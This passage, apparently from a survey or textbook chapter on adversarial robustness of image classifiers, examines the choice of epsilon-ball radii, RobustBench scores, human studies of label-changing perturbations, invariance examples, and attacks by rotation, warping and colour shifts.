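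The ℓ∞ radii for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.3 and 8/255, come from Mądry and colleagues, who trained and tested their models at these values in 2017. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used 0.25 on MNIST. Neither group reported showing people altered images to find out at what radius a change becomes visible or changes the label. Later researchers had good reason to keep the same radii, since a defence tested at 6/255 could not be compared with earlier ones. Some papers round 8/255 to 0.031, which is about 7.9/255, and RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* marks these models with a note. The ranking's oldest entries for ImageNet at 4/255 and for CIFAR-10 at 0.5 in ℓ2 date from 2019.

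The MNIST radius of 0.3 is nearly ten times 8/255. A change of that size is easy to see, but the digit usually remains readable because most pixels in MNIST are close to black or white. The change can raise a black pixel to 0.3 and lower a white one to 0.7, so rounding each pixel to the nearer extreme recovers the original. The same radius would do far more damage to a photograph, where much of the content lies in differences between greys.

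A radius may allow changes that people notice, or changes that lead them to label the picture differently. The restricted definition requires only that the label stay the same, so a visible change can still meet it, and an invisible change is safe. Most tests on people have nevertheless measured whether they notice the change.

The answers vary with the pictures and the method. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers looked at pairs of face photographs and tried to identify the altered one. They were right 35% of the time at a radius of 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. The paper describes the result at 4/255 as chance level, but if the volunteers had to pick one picture from each pair, guessing would be right half the time, so 35% is oddly low. The study used 30 pairs at each radius, from only ten people's faces.

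In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean pictures and labelled each one as altered or clean. They flagged 42% of the altered pictures at an epsilon of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. These rates are hard to interpret alone, because people who rarely flag anything will also leave visible changes unflagged.

A second test in the same paper shows more clearly that attacks with the same radius can differ in visibility. Ten participants each looked at 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with a radius of 16/255, and chose the 20 that seemed most altered. They chose 84% of the pictures from one attack and only about 30% of those from each of two others. Every picture was altered and each participant had to choose half, so the percentages only rank the attacks by how visible their changes were.

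Researchers also disagree about which perturbations to call small. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts examined physical adversarial examples and voted that noise levels of 16/255 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 20 in ℓ1 were imperceptible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey of 330 people. The survey's instructions used a picture at 8/255 as the example of a "highly perturbed" image.

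Other researchers measure the distortion with a program such as LPIPS, an image distance that compares a neural network's internal activations for two images, using weights fitted to human judgements. In *RAID* (2025), a test set for detectors of AI-generated images, the average LPIPS distance was 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. *RAID* does not call any of these changes imperceptible, because a low distance is not evidence of what people see. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), attacks at 8/255 had an average distance of 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the picture as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping it by two pixels and resizing it. The paper describes the changes made by its attacks as small, but noticeable in some pictures on close inspection.

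8/255 is a reasonable round number near the limit of what people notice, not a measured threshold. Evidence about visibility is also little help in justifying the 0.3 used for MNIST, because anyone can see a perturbation that large.

### Scores on RobustBench

RobustBench has ranked defended classifiers since 2020, using AutoAttack and the usual radii. It accepts only models that have usable gradients, give the same output every time and do not run an optimisation to classify an image. Models that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. The rules also exclude randomized smoothing, although the project acknowledges that methods with proofs of robustness are an exception.

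The table compares the best scores in late 2020 with those in two later records. The middle columns come from the project's own list, as copied in *robustbench*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software. Ecosyste.ms dates the project's last file update to March 2025. The final column gives the highest AutoAttack scores that Bunzel collected for a July 2026 paper.

| Dataset and ball | Best in late 2020 | Best on the 2025 list | Ordinary accuracy of that model | Highest AutoAttack score, 2026 |
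|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 65.87% | 73.71% | 93.68% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 80.53% | 84.97% | 95.54% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | – | 42.66% | 75.22% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | – | 59.68% | 78.62% | 62.12% |

In the two later records, the scores differ for models that use a method called MeanSparse. These models are at the top of all four of Bunzel's rows, but the project's list gives them lower scores, for example 73.10% instead of 75.28% on CIFAR-10. The difference may arise because RobustBench accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular model as well as from AutoAttack. If so, the lower scores are the better estimates, since every attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the model with 73.71% first on CIFAR-10.

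Progress in defending against adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10 has slowed. An ordinary network classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but none under attack. Mądry and colleagues' model reaches 44.04% under attack, and the best model of late 2020 reached 65.87%. Accuracy under attack has risen about eight points since then. According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

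Robustness inside the ball also lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs. Bunzel found that 186 robust models trailed the best undefended classifier by an average of 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the ball. The average gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points when each model was compared with an undefended network of the same or a related design. About half of these comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a score for the exact one. With exact matches only, the range was 4 to 14 points.

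In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) built the model that scored 73.71% and estimated how much more computation could raise that score. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90%. Matching people on this test would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors available at the time. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments, and a better training method could change them.

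### Is passing the test necessary?

A classifier can be robust in the ball and still fail against an attacker who submits inputs outside it. Carlini and colleagues accept this but argue that a classifier that fails in the ball will "almost certainly" also fail against more realistic attackers. If N(x) is the set of all inputs a real attacker may submit, and the ball is part of N(x), then any error in the ball is also an error in N(x), so robustness in the ball is necessary for real security.

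The inference requires the ball to lie inside N(x), but part of the ball may fall outside N(x) when the attacker has little control over the input. Someone who holds a printed picture in front of a camera cannot set each pixel to an exact value, so they may be unable to cause an error that depends on exact values. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers often assume direct access to the pixels without stating it. The inference is safest for attackers who have that access, such as those who upload a file.

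The ball definition also requires every label change inside the ball to be a real mistake, which fails if ε is too large. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.5 in ℓ∞, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey by moving each pixel to 0.5. A classifier gives that grey picture one label, so it can be robust only on pictures with that label. With ten equally common classes, no classifier could have a robust accuracy above 10%, so even an excellent one would fail the test.

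The customary 8/255 is far smaller than that, but Bartoldson and colleagues found signs of the same problem. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures that the team's best model got wrong under AutoAttack. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence, which left 727 invalid pictures. If a classifier is right to change its label on those, we should expect it to score at most about 93% on the 10,000 test pictures. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar impression, without a formal study, that attacks at 8/255 that fooled its model often also changed what people saw.

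The ceiling is imprecise because it relies on four raters, three of them from the team that built the model. The invalid pictures also come from attacks on one unusually robust network, and attacks on another network would produce different ones. But even if the estimate is right, invalid pictures account for only about seven of the 26 points that the best model loses, and for a small share of the errors of an undefended network that scores zero. Low scores at 8/255 therefore still reflect real errors. Near 90%, a further gain could mean that a classifier has learned to ignore changes that would lead people to choose a different label.

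The argument is strongest at small radii. A perturbation of at most 1/255 almost certainly leaves the true label unchanged, so a misclassification there is a real error, though correct classification is only weak evidence of robustness. Correct classification at a larger radius would be stronger evidence, but a failure is less clearly an error because the perturbation may have changed the true label. A curve of robust accuracy against ε, like those Dong and colleagues plot, shows results at both small and large radii, which a score at a single radius does not.

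## Can the right answer change inside the ball?

The right answer can change inside the ball if the ball is large enough. A classifier can then be wrong either by changing its label when the true label stays the same or by keeping its label when the true label changes. Let x be an input that f classifies correctly, so f(x) = O(x) = y, and let x′ be a point in the ball around x.

- x′ is a sensitivity example if f(x′) ≠ y although O(x′) = y.
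- x′ is an invariance example if f(x′) = y although O(x′) is another class.

The garbage label ⊥ does not count as another class, so an invariance example has to look like a different digit, not an unrecognizable one. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) makes O(x′) = y part of the definition of a sensitivity example, whereas the restricted definition assumes it. The same five researchers later published the study by Tramèr and colleagues.

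Attacks such as PGD look for a change in the classifier's label, so they cannot find invariance examples. In the extreme case, a classifier that outputs "7" for every input has no sensitivity examples. Its robust accuracy is low because it mislabels most unaltered digits, but robust accuracy can miss subtler cases.

Jacobsen and colleagues built a subtler case from two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. Their classifier predicts which sphere a point is on but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It is right about nearly every random point. However, an attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and scale up only the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, which takes an ℓ2 change of about 0.7 for a typical point. The classifier's output is still "inner", so this is an invariance example. An attacker can also start from a point on the outer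 sphere, scale down the other 490 coordinates and scale up the ignored ones to compensate. The point stays on the outer sphere but the output changes to "inner", so this is a sensitivity example. Each attack works on only one sphere, so a test that used one attack would miss the failures on the other sphere.

### When two balls overlap

At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, every ball contains the same flat grey image. A classifier gives that image only one label, so it can be right throughout a ball only for inputs from that class.

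The same argument works for any two images x and u with different labels that are at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint m = (x + u)/2 is a valid image, and

$$\|m - x\| = \|m - u\| = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - u\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The point m is in both balls, and f(m) cannot equal both labels, so f can be robust on at most one of the two images. Perfect robust accuracy therefore requires any two images with different labels to be more than 2ε apart.

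For a finite dataset, this condition is also sufficient. Consider a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the dataset and gives each new input the label of the closest stored image. If x′ is in the ball of x, and u has a different label from x, then

$$\|x' - u\| \ge \|x - u\| - \|x' - x\| > 2\varepsilon - \varepsilon = \varepsilon.$$

Since x is within ε of x′, the closest stored image must have the same label as x. By the dataset's labels, the classifier is therefore right at every point in every ball.

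Both arguments use only the true labels of the stored images. If every pixel in a set of digits is exactly 0 or 1, any two different images are an ℓ∞ distance of 1 apart, so the 2ε condition holds for every ε below 0.5. A classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white undoes any change smaller than 0.5, so its robust accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a readable 4 by drawing extra strokes with a brightness of 0.49. Rounding erases the strokes, so the classifier still outputs 1. Jacobsen and colleagues show such a pair, a 1 and a 4 that look different but are identical after rounding.

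### Turning one digit into another

To find out how often this happens at the usual MNIST radii, Tramèr and colleagues altered digits to change what people see. They made the images without using a classifier, so they could test many classifiers on the same set and needed to collect human labels only once.

For the ℓ∞ images, they chose a target digit for each original, for example a 4 or a 7 for a 1. They rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of the target digit to find a close match for the original, then moved every pixel of the original towards that match by at most ε. For ℓ0, they looked for the closest transformed image with any other label. Many of the pixels that differed between the two images do not affect which digit people see, so they used a program to group the differing pixels into clusters and try adding each combination of clusters to the original. They then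 used a generative model to select the most convincing result. This halved the number of changed pixels on average.

One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. The table gives the share of altered digits that received a new label under the 70% agreement rule.

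| Limit on the change | Made by a program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | – |

Some of these figures may be slightly too high. For the ℓ0 images, the paper lists 55 with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, a total of 107 when there were only 100 images. Jacobsen and colleagues give the same 55% and 21% in a table, but in their text they count only 48 and 14 images under the 70% rule. The higher figures may include images whose most common answer was new but fell short of 70%.

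A program's success rate is only a lower bound on how often the ball contains a label-changing image, because a better method might find more. The gap between 37% and 88% at ε = 0.4 suggests that the program missed many of these images.

### Robust classifiers on the altered digits

The next table compares each classifier's robust accuracy, which uses the original labels, with how often it agrees with people on the program-made images whose label had changed. Binary-ABS is a classifier that rounds pixels to black or white.

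| Classifier | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.3 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

At 0.3, the two classifiers with the highest robust accuracy never agreed with people. Agreement is higher at 0.4 because a larger change is more likely to alter the classifier's label too. These percentages come from only 21 images at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. The ℓ2 classifier also had low agreement with people, even though it isn't robust in ℓ∞.

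Tramèr and colleagues found stronger evidence by training a series of networks with the same design at ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the training radius rose, and it was already below that of an undefended network at radii under 0.1. The network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, but it did worse than an undefended network on the invariance examples at 0.3. Training had made it ignore meaningful changes of that size while giving it almost no protection against meaningless ones.

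They also tested a classifier certified at ε = 0.4. Its designers had proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test digits, it outputs the original digit's correct label at every point of the ball. On all 100 program-made images at 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people on 12%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

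The certificate is still mathematically correct, because it is a proof about f and does not involve O. The classifier kept its label in every certified ball, including on images that people read as another digit. Under the broad definition, its robust accuracy on the 50 hand-altered digits is at most 12%.

### The trade-off

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of radius avoids both kinds of mistake. They define the distance from x to the nearest image with another true label as

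$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

Suppose some harmless change to x is larger than ε*(x). A classifier that is robust only within a radius below ε*(x) may still be wrong after that change, because the changed image lies outside the ball. If we enlarge the ball to include the changed image, it also includes an image with a different true label, and a classifier that gives the whole ball x's label gets that image wrong.

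In an ImageNet example from Jacobsen and colleagues, noise with an ℓ2 length of 24.3 is almost invisible in a photograph of a tennis ball and a strawberry, while a change of length 23.2 removes the tennis ball. An epsilon-ball large enough to include the noisy picture may therefore also include one whose correct label is "strawberry". Goodfellow makes a similar comparison on MNIST, where some pairs of different digits are closer together under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. A distance without this flaw would already solve the classification task.

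This argument shows that a ball cannot both include every harmless change and exclude every harmful one, but not that a small ball is unsafe. The changes to the tennis-ball picture are about eight times the usual ℓ2 radius for ImageNet, and a classifier that is robust at a radius below ε*(x) could in principle label everything outside the ball correctly. The claim that training at small radii makes networks worse on larger, meaningful changes is based on the MNIST experiments.

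Tramèr and colleagues argue that a classifier can ignore meaningful changes and still do well on test data by relying on features that predict the label in the dataset but not in general. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue to an 8, because the digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Changing each pixel by up to 0.4 barely affects this count, so robust training encourages classifiers to use it.

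The true label can change inside the ball in a simple two-class problem. Suppose the true label is the sign of x₁, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. A second input, x₂, is +1 or −1, and in the cleaned-up dataset its sign matches the true label, say, 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₂ is about 99% accurate, and no ℓ∞ change below 1 can alter its prediction. But an attacker who moves x₁ toward zero by slightly more than 0.5 reverses the true label, while the classifier's prediction stays the same.

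If we know that x₂ should not matter, we can vary it at random during training and force the classifier to use x₁. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits before attacking them. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

### Tests on photographs

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested digits and small photographs on 399 people. Each participant saw unaltered images, images altered only to fool a classifier, or images altered to mislead people as well. A team member made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor. For the photographs, a program combined an ordinary attack with a measure of structural similarity, raising the similarity to keep a picture recognisable or lowering it to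 mislead people. The table shows how often participants chose the original label.

| Dataset and change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the classifier | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0, 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Images at the same distance from the original can therefore be easy or hard to recognise, depending on how the attacker uses the budget. Most ordinary attacks do not try to change what people see. In a 2015 study with 349 participants, Papernot and colleagues also found that people could still recognise the great majority of their attacked digits.

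The misled participants in the digit test were confident, averaging 4.19 on a scale of 1 to 5, so they probably saw clear examples of other digits. For the photographs, average confidence was only about 3. Participants had to choose one of ten labels, with no option for "none of these", so many of the pictures may have belonged to the garbage class ⊥ rather than to another class. The changes to the photographs were also large, at 12 times the usual ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 and about three times the usual ℓ∞ radius.

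The best evidence at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who found that 727 of the 2,629 pictures AutoAttack had used to fool their network were invalid. The three human raters were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the clean versions. In 39% of the invalid pictures, or about 280, most of the raters and the network gave the same wrong label. The others showed no clear object. This is evidence that true labels change inside a ball of the usual size, but the study did not look for invariance examples. The raters never saw attacked versions of the 7,371 pictures on which the network had kept its label, and the researchers assumed that people would label all of those correctly.

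People can also be swayed by changes that leave the original object recognisable. In one experiment in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), participants saw a picture briefly and had to choose between two wrong labels. A perturbation made with neural networks shifted their choices towards the label it targeted. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, objects that the effects were small, the changes were visible, and blur or other distortions might explain the effects. The forced choice partly answers the last objection, because general blur would not obviously favour the targeted label. But a slight bias under time pressure does not mean the true label has changed, since competent people with enough time might still choose the original one.

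Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues (2023) in which small ℓ2 changes to ImageNet pictures fooled people even when they had extra time. The changes fooled people more easily when the attacked network was robust.

### Targeted attacks on robust models

An attacker can make an undefended network output "bird" by adding a pattern that looks like noise. A robust network resists such patterns, so the attacker may have to change features that people also use to recognise birds. Bartoldson and colleagues saw this in their invalid pictures, where the changes seemed to add parts of birds, deer or dogs.

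Tramèr and colleagues cite similar results at larger radii. Using a network that was robust to only very small changes, other researchers made changes of 32/255 that gradually turned CIFAR-10 pictures of one class into another. The dam that came to look like bubbles, described earlier, may also be an example.

When the picture begins to depict the target, the usual scoring of a targeted attack goes wrong. The attack succeeds if f(x′) = t, but if O(x′) = t as well, the classifier is right. There are four possible outcomes if people see either the original class y or the target t:

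| | Classifier outputs y | Classifier outputs t |
|---|---|---|
| People see y | Correct, and the attack fails | Wrong, and the attack succeeds |
| People see t | Wrong, but the attack fails | Correct, but the attack succeeds |

The success rate therefore counts some correct answers as successful attacks and leaves out the invariance examples. Counting only real targeted errors would require O(x′) ≠ t as well as f(x′) = t. Untargeted tests have the same problem. On about 280 of Bartoldson and colleagues' pictures, their network was marked wrong for giving the answer that most of the people gave.

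Whether the right answer changes also depends on the target class. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. A small change may be enough to turn an image into one of a similar class, but a change of the same size could not turn a cat into a convincing lorry. When a targeted attack succeeds with an unrelated class, the model is therefore more likely to have made a real error.

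### Can the ball be made safe?

One reply to these results is that real images of different classes are far apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label in four datasets. Apart from a handful of very noisy examples, the distances were more than twice the usual attack radii. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) also reports a gap several times larger than ε. By the nearest-neighbour argument, the dataset's labels alone do not prevent a classifier from being robust on these images. A nearest-neighbour classifier may still do badly on new images, because a new image can be closer to a stored image of another class than to any of its own.

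Separation between the images in a dataset does not guarantee that the true label is constant around each of them, because the dataset does not include the altered images that people read differently. For the certified MNIST classifier, any two certified digits with different labels must be more than 0.8 apart, or their balls would overlap and the proof would fail. Yet people's labels changed in 88% of the hand-made images within 0.4. Under ℓ0, the closest pair of different digits in Goodfellow's comparison, which leaves out the 1s, is a 3 and a 7 that differ in 63 pixels, but Tramèr and colleagues turned one digit into another by changing only about 26.

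A better reply is to use a smaller radius. Sharif and colleagues accept that people might not be fooled at thresholds lower than those in their study, but they warn that ordinary attacks might then fail too, which would make the test easier for a defender. Tramèr and colleagues measured a loss of agreement at training radii below 0.1, but the altered digits were 0.3 or 0.4 away. This result does not refute the reply either, because the labels inside the small balls may all have been correct, with the harm appearing only outside them.

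The radius could also vary from image to image, as Sharif and colleagues suggest, but they note that without an automatic method, people would have to help set it for every picture. The obvious choice is a radius just below ε*(x), which depends on human judgement. Half the distance to the nearest differently labelled image is easy to compute, but it is larger than ε*(x) for many digits, as the certified classifier shows. It also seems a poor guide for training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), which studied random corruption rather than attacks, found the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a training radius less than a fifth of the value suggested by class separation.

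Bartoldson and colleagues instead keep the radius and drop the pictures that an attack has made invalid. This raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and their estimate of average human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. But people would have to label a new set of attacked pictures for each network.

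## Which harmless changes lie outside the ball?

Many changes that preserve a picture's meaning move it far outside any commonly used epsilon-ball. For example, a 32 × 32 greyscale image might have vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). Shifting the stripes one pixel to the right, and continuing the pattern at the left edge, swaps black and white everywhere, so all 1,024 values change by 1. The ℓ∞ distance between the two images is 1 and the ℓ2 distance is √1024 = 32, although they look the same.

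The shifted stripes are as far from the original as any valid picture can be, because no pixel can change by more than 1. A ball large enough to include them would include every possible picture of that size. Moving the stripes by two pixels brings back the original, at distance zero, so the distance doesn't grow steadily with the shift either.

Stripes this thin are an extreme case. If the stripes are eight pixels wide, a one-pixel shift changes only an eighth of the values, and the ℓ2 distance falls to about 11.3. If the picture is a smooth gradient that brightens by 1/32 per column, a one-pixel shift to the left changes every value by just under 8/255, so the shifted picture is inside the usual ℓ∞ ball for CIFAR-10. The distance depends on how sharp the picture's edges are, though a person may not notice the shift in any of these cases.

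Borji proposes removing the epsilon-ball from the definition and allowing any change that keeps the true label. An input x′ is then an adversarial example for x if it has the same true label, O(x′) = O(x), but the model f misclassifies it, f(x′) ≠ O(x). This definition covers rotation, scaling and blur, but someone still has to supply O(x′). In practice, researchers choose a family of changes they expect to be harmless, such as small rotations, and search within it for adversarial examples.

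### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate a picture by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction. That is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 for ImageNet. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta_u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta_v.$$

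The attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle θ and the shifts δ_u and δ_v, so it is practical to try every combination on a grid. With 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, the grid has 775 versions of each picture. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered pictures, on pictures with one random change, on the worst of ten random changes, and on the worst version in the grid.

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of ten | Worst in grid |
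|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 98.7% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

The adversarially trained networks were similar to those of Mądry and colleagues. Training in the ℓ∞ ball hardly helped against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it made the network much less accurate on rotated and shifted images. The shifts caused the drop on MNIST. With shifts alone, the ordinary network was 89.8% accurate and the adversarially trained one 34.1%, while with rotations alone both were just over 70% accurate.

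Gradients work well inside the ball but help little with rotations and shifts. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps on the angle and the two shifts left an accuracy of 62.7%, no better for the attacker than one random change. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many poor local maxima, whereas Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD runs in the ℓ∞ ball ended at similar losses. An attacker can do without gradients, though, since trying ten random changes per picture fooled the network on most pictures.

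Part of the drop could have come from cutting off the edges of the pictures, so the researchers added a black border around each picture to prevent this and retrained the networks on the bordered pictures. The worst version in the grid still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. The researchers didn't ask people to label the altered pictures. A photograph of a dog tilted by 30° plainly still shows a dog, but the tilt is easy to see, so these changes are harmless only in the sense that they keep the label.

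### Warps and new colours

A rotation moves all the pixels by one rule. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, instead let each pixel have its own displacement (Δu, Δv). The new pixel takes its brightness from the displaced position in the original, or from a weighted average of the four nearest pixels if that position falls between them. The attack minimises

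$$L_{\text{adv}} + \tau \sum_{p}\ \sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q)^2},$$

where L_adv is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss for a chosen target, N(p) is the set of pixels next to p, and τ sets the weight of the second term. That term penalises neighbouring pixels for moving differently, which keeps the warp smooth. A shift of the whole picture has no penalty at all, because every displacement is the same.

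The attack succeeded on at least 98.8% of the pictures against undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Against adversarially trained networks it succeeded on 28% to 50%, while the fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's attack, kept inside the usual ℓ∞ balls, succeeded on at most 23%. The warps had no fixed limit, so these rates can't be compared as directly as the rates of two attacks in the same ball.

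Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 people an original photograph and a warped version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Over 2,740 trials, people chose the warped version 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they could see no difference. The warped versions were ImageNet-style photographs altered to fool an undefended network. Fooling a robust network may take larger warps, and the study didn't measure how visible those are.

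Colour changes can produce even larger pixel distances. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) describes each pixel by its hue (its place on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue levels). The attack adds one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation, and leaves the value unchanged. It tries up to 1,000 random pairs of numbers, starting with small saturation changes. Turning a pure red pixel (1, 0, 0) into cyan (0, 1, 1) changes all three colour levels by 1. For an all-red CIFAR-10 picture turned cyan, the ℓ2 distance is √3072, or about 55, which is over 100 times the usual radius.

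The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7% for an ordinary network and from 87.3% to 8.4% for Mądry and colleagues' robust network. A single random change of hue fooled the ordinary network on more than 14% of the pictures.

Forcing a particular wrong label was much harder. The targeted attack succeeded in 35.4% of cases on the ordinary network, or for about three of the nine wrong labels on average. Hosseini and Poovendran attribute this to the attack having only two numbers to adjust. In the ε-ball, where the attacker can adjust thousands of values separately, attacks on undefended networks can produce almost any chosen label. The gap between untargeted and targeted attacks therefore depends on the permitted changes as well as on the classifier.

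*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives the attacker more freedom by applying a single function to the colours, so pixels that started the same colour still match afterwards. In one example, limiting the changes in red, green and blue levels produced bright green patches, while limiting them in CIELUV, a colour scale designed to match perceived differences, gave a more natural picture.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) separates two requirements for such changes. The first is that people's most common label for the picture stays the same. The second is that people rate the altered picture as no more "modified" than unaltered pictures from the same source, within a stated tolerance. In tests with 346 people, none of the six attacks studied produced imperceptible changes. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator.

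A purple frog is still a frog, so an attack can meet the first requirement and fail the second. But colour may decide whether a fruit is labelled a lemon or a lime. Hosseini and Poovendran judged from examples that the objects stayed recognisable, and did not test this on people.

### Training on several kinds of change

The obvious remedy is to include the new changes in training. Engstrom and colleagues first trained on randomly rotated and shifted pictures, which raised accuracy on the worst version in the grid from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31.4% to 32.9% on ImageNet. They then tried ten random changes on each training picture and trained on the one with the highest loss, which gave 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet. They also classified several randomly moved copies of each picture at test time and took a vote, which raised the best results to 82% on CIFAR-10 and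 56% on ImageNet.

Training on the worst of ten took about six times as long as ordinary training, because the network had to classify ten versions of each picture instead of one. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 92.6% to 91.3% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at about 76% on ImageNet. Hosseini and Poovendran's network trained on colour shifts was 69.1% accurate under their attack, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 93.6% to 89.9%. They expected it to remain vulnerable to other kinds of change.

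To cover several ε-balls, a defender can attack every training picture once in each ball, then train on the most damaging result or on all of them. With ten steps of PGD, adversarial training in one ball takes about 11 passes through the network for each picture, ten for the attack and one for learning. Three balls take about 31 passes if the defender trains only on the most damaging result.

Two robustness requirements can also conflict in a way that no amount of computation can resolve. Suppose x is an all-black picture, and u is a picture of another class with one pixel at 0.9, thirty pixels at 0.1 and the rest black. We want a classifier to label both pictures correctly after any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.1 or any ℓ1 change of up to 1.

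- A classifier that checks whether the bright pixel is above 0.45 is right throughout the ℓ∞ balls, but an ℓ1 change of 0.5 to that pixel fools it.
- A classifier that checks whether the thirty faint pixels add up to more than 1.5 is right throughout the ℓ1 balls, because the total is 0 for x and 3 for u and can change by at most 1. But an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 to each faint pixel can move the total by 3.

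No other classifier can be robust in both norms here. The picture with the thirty faint pixels at 0.1 and everything else black is within 0.1 of x in ℓ∞ and within 0.9 of u in ℓ1, so a robust classifier would have to give it both labels. This is the overlap argument from the previous section, applied to two balls of different shapes. Robustness in one norm can therefore exclude robustness in another, but the example doesn't show that the usual radii cause such a conflict on real photographs.

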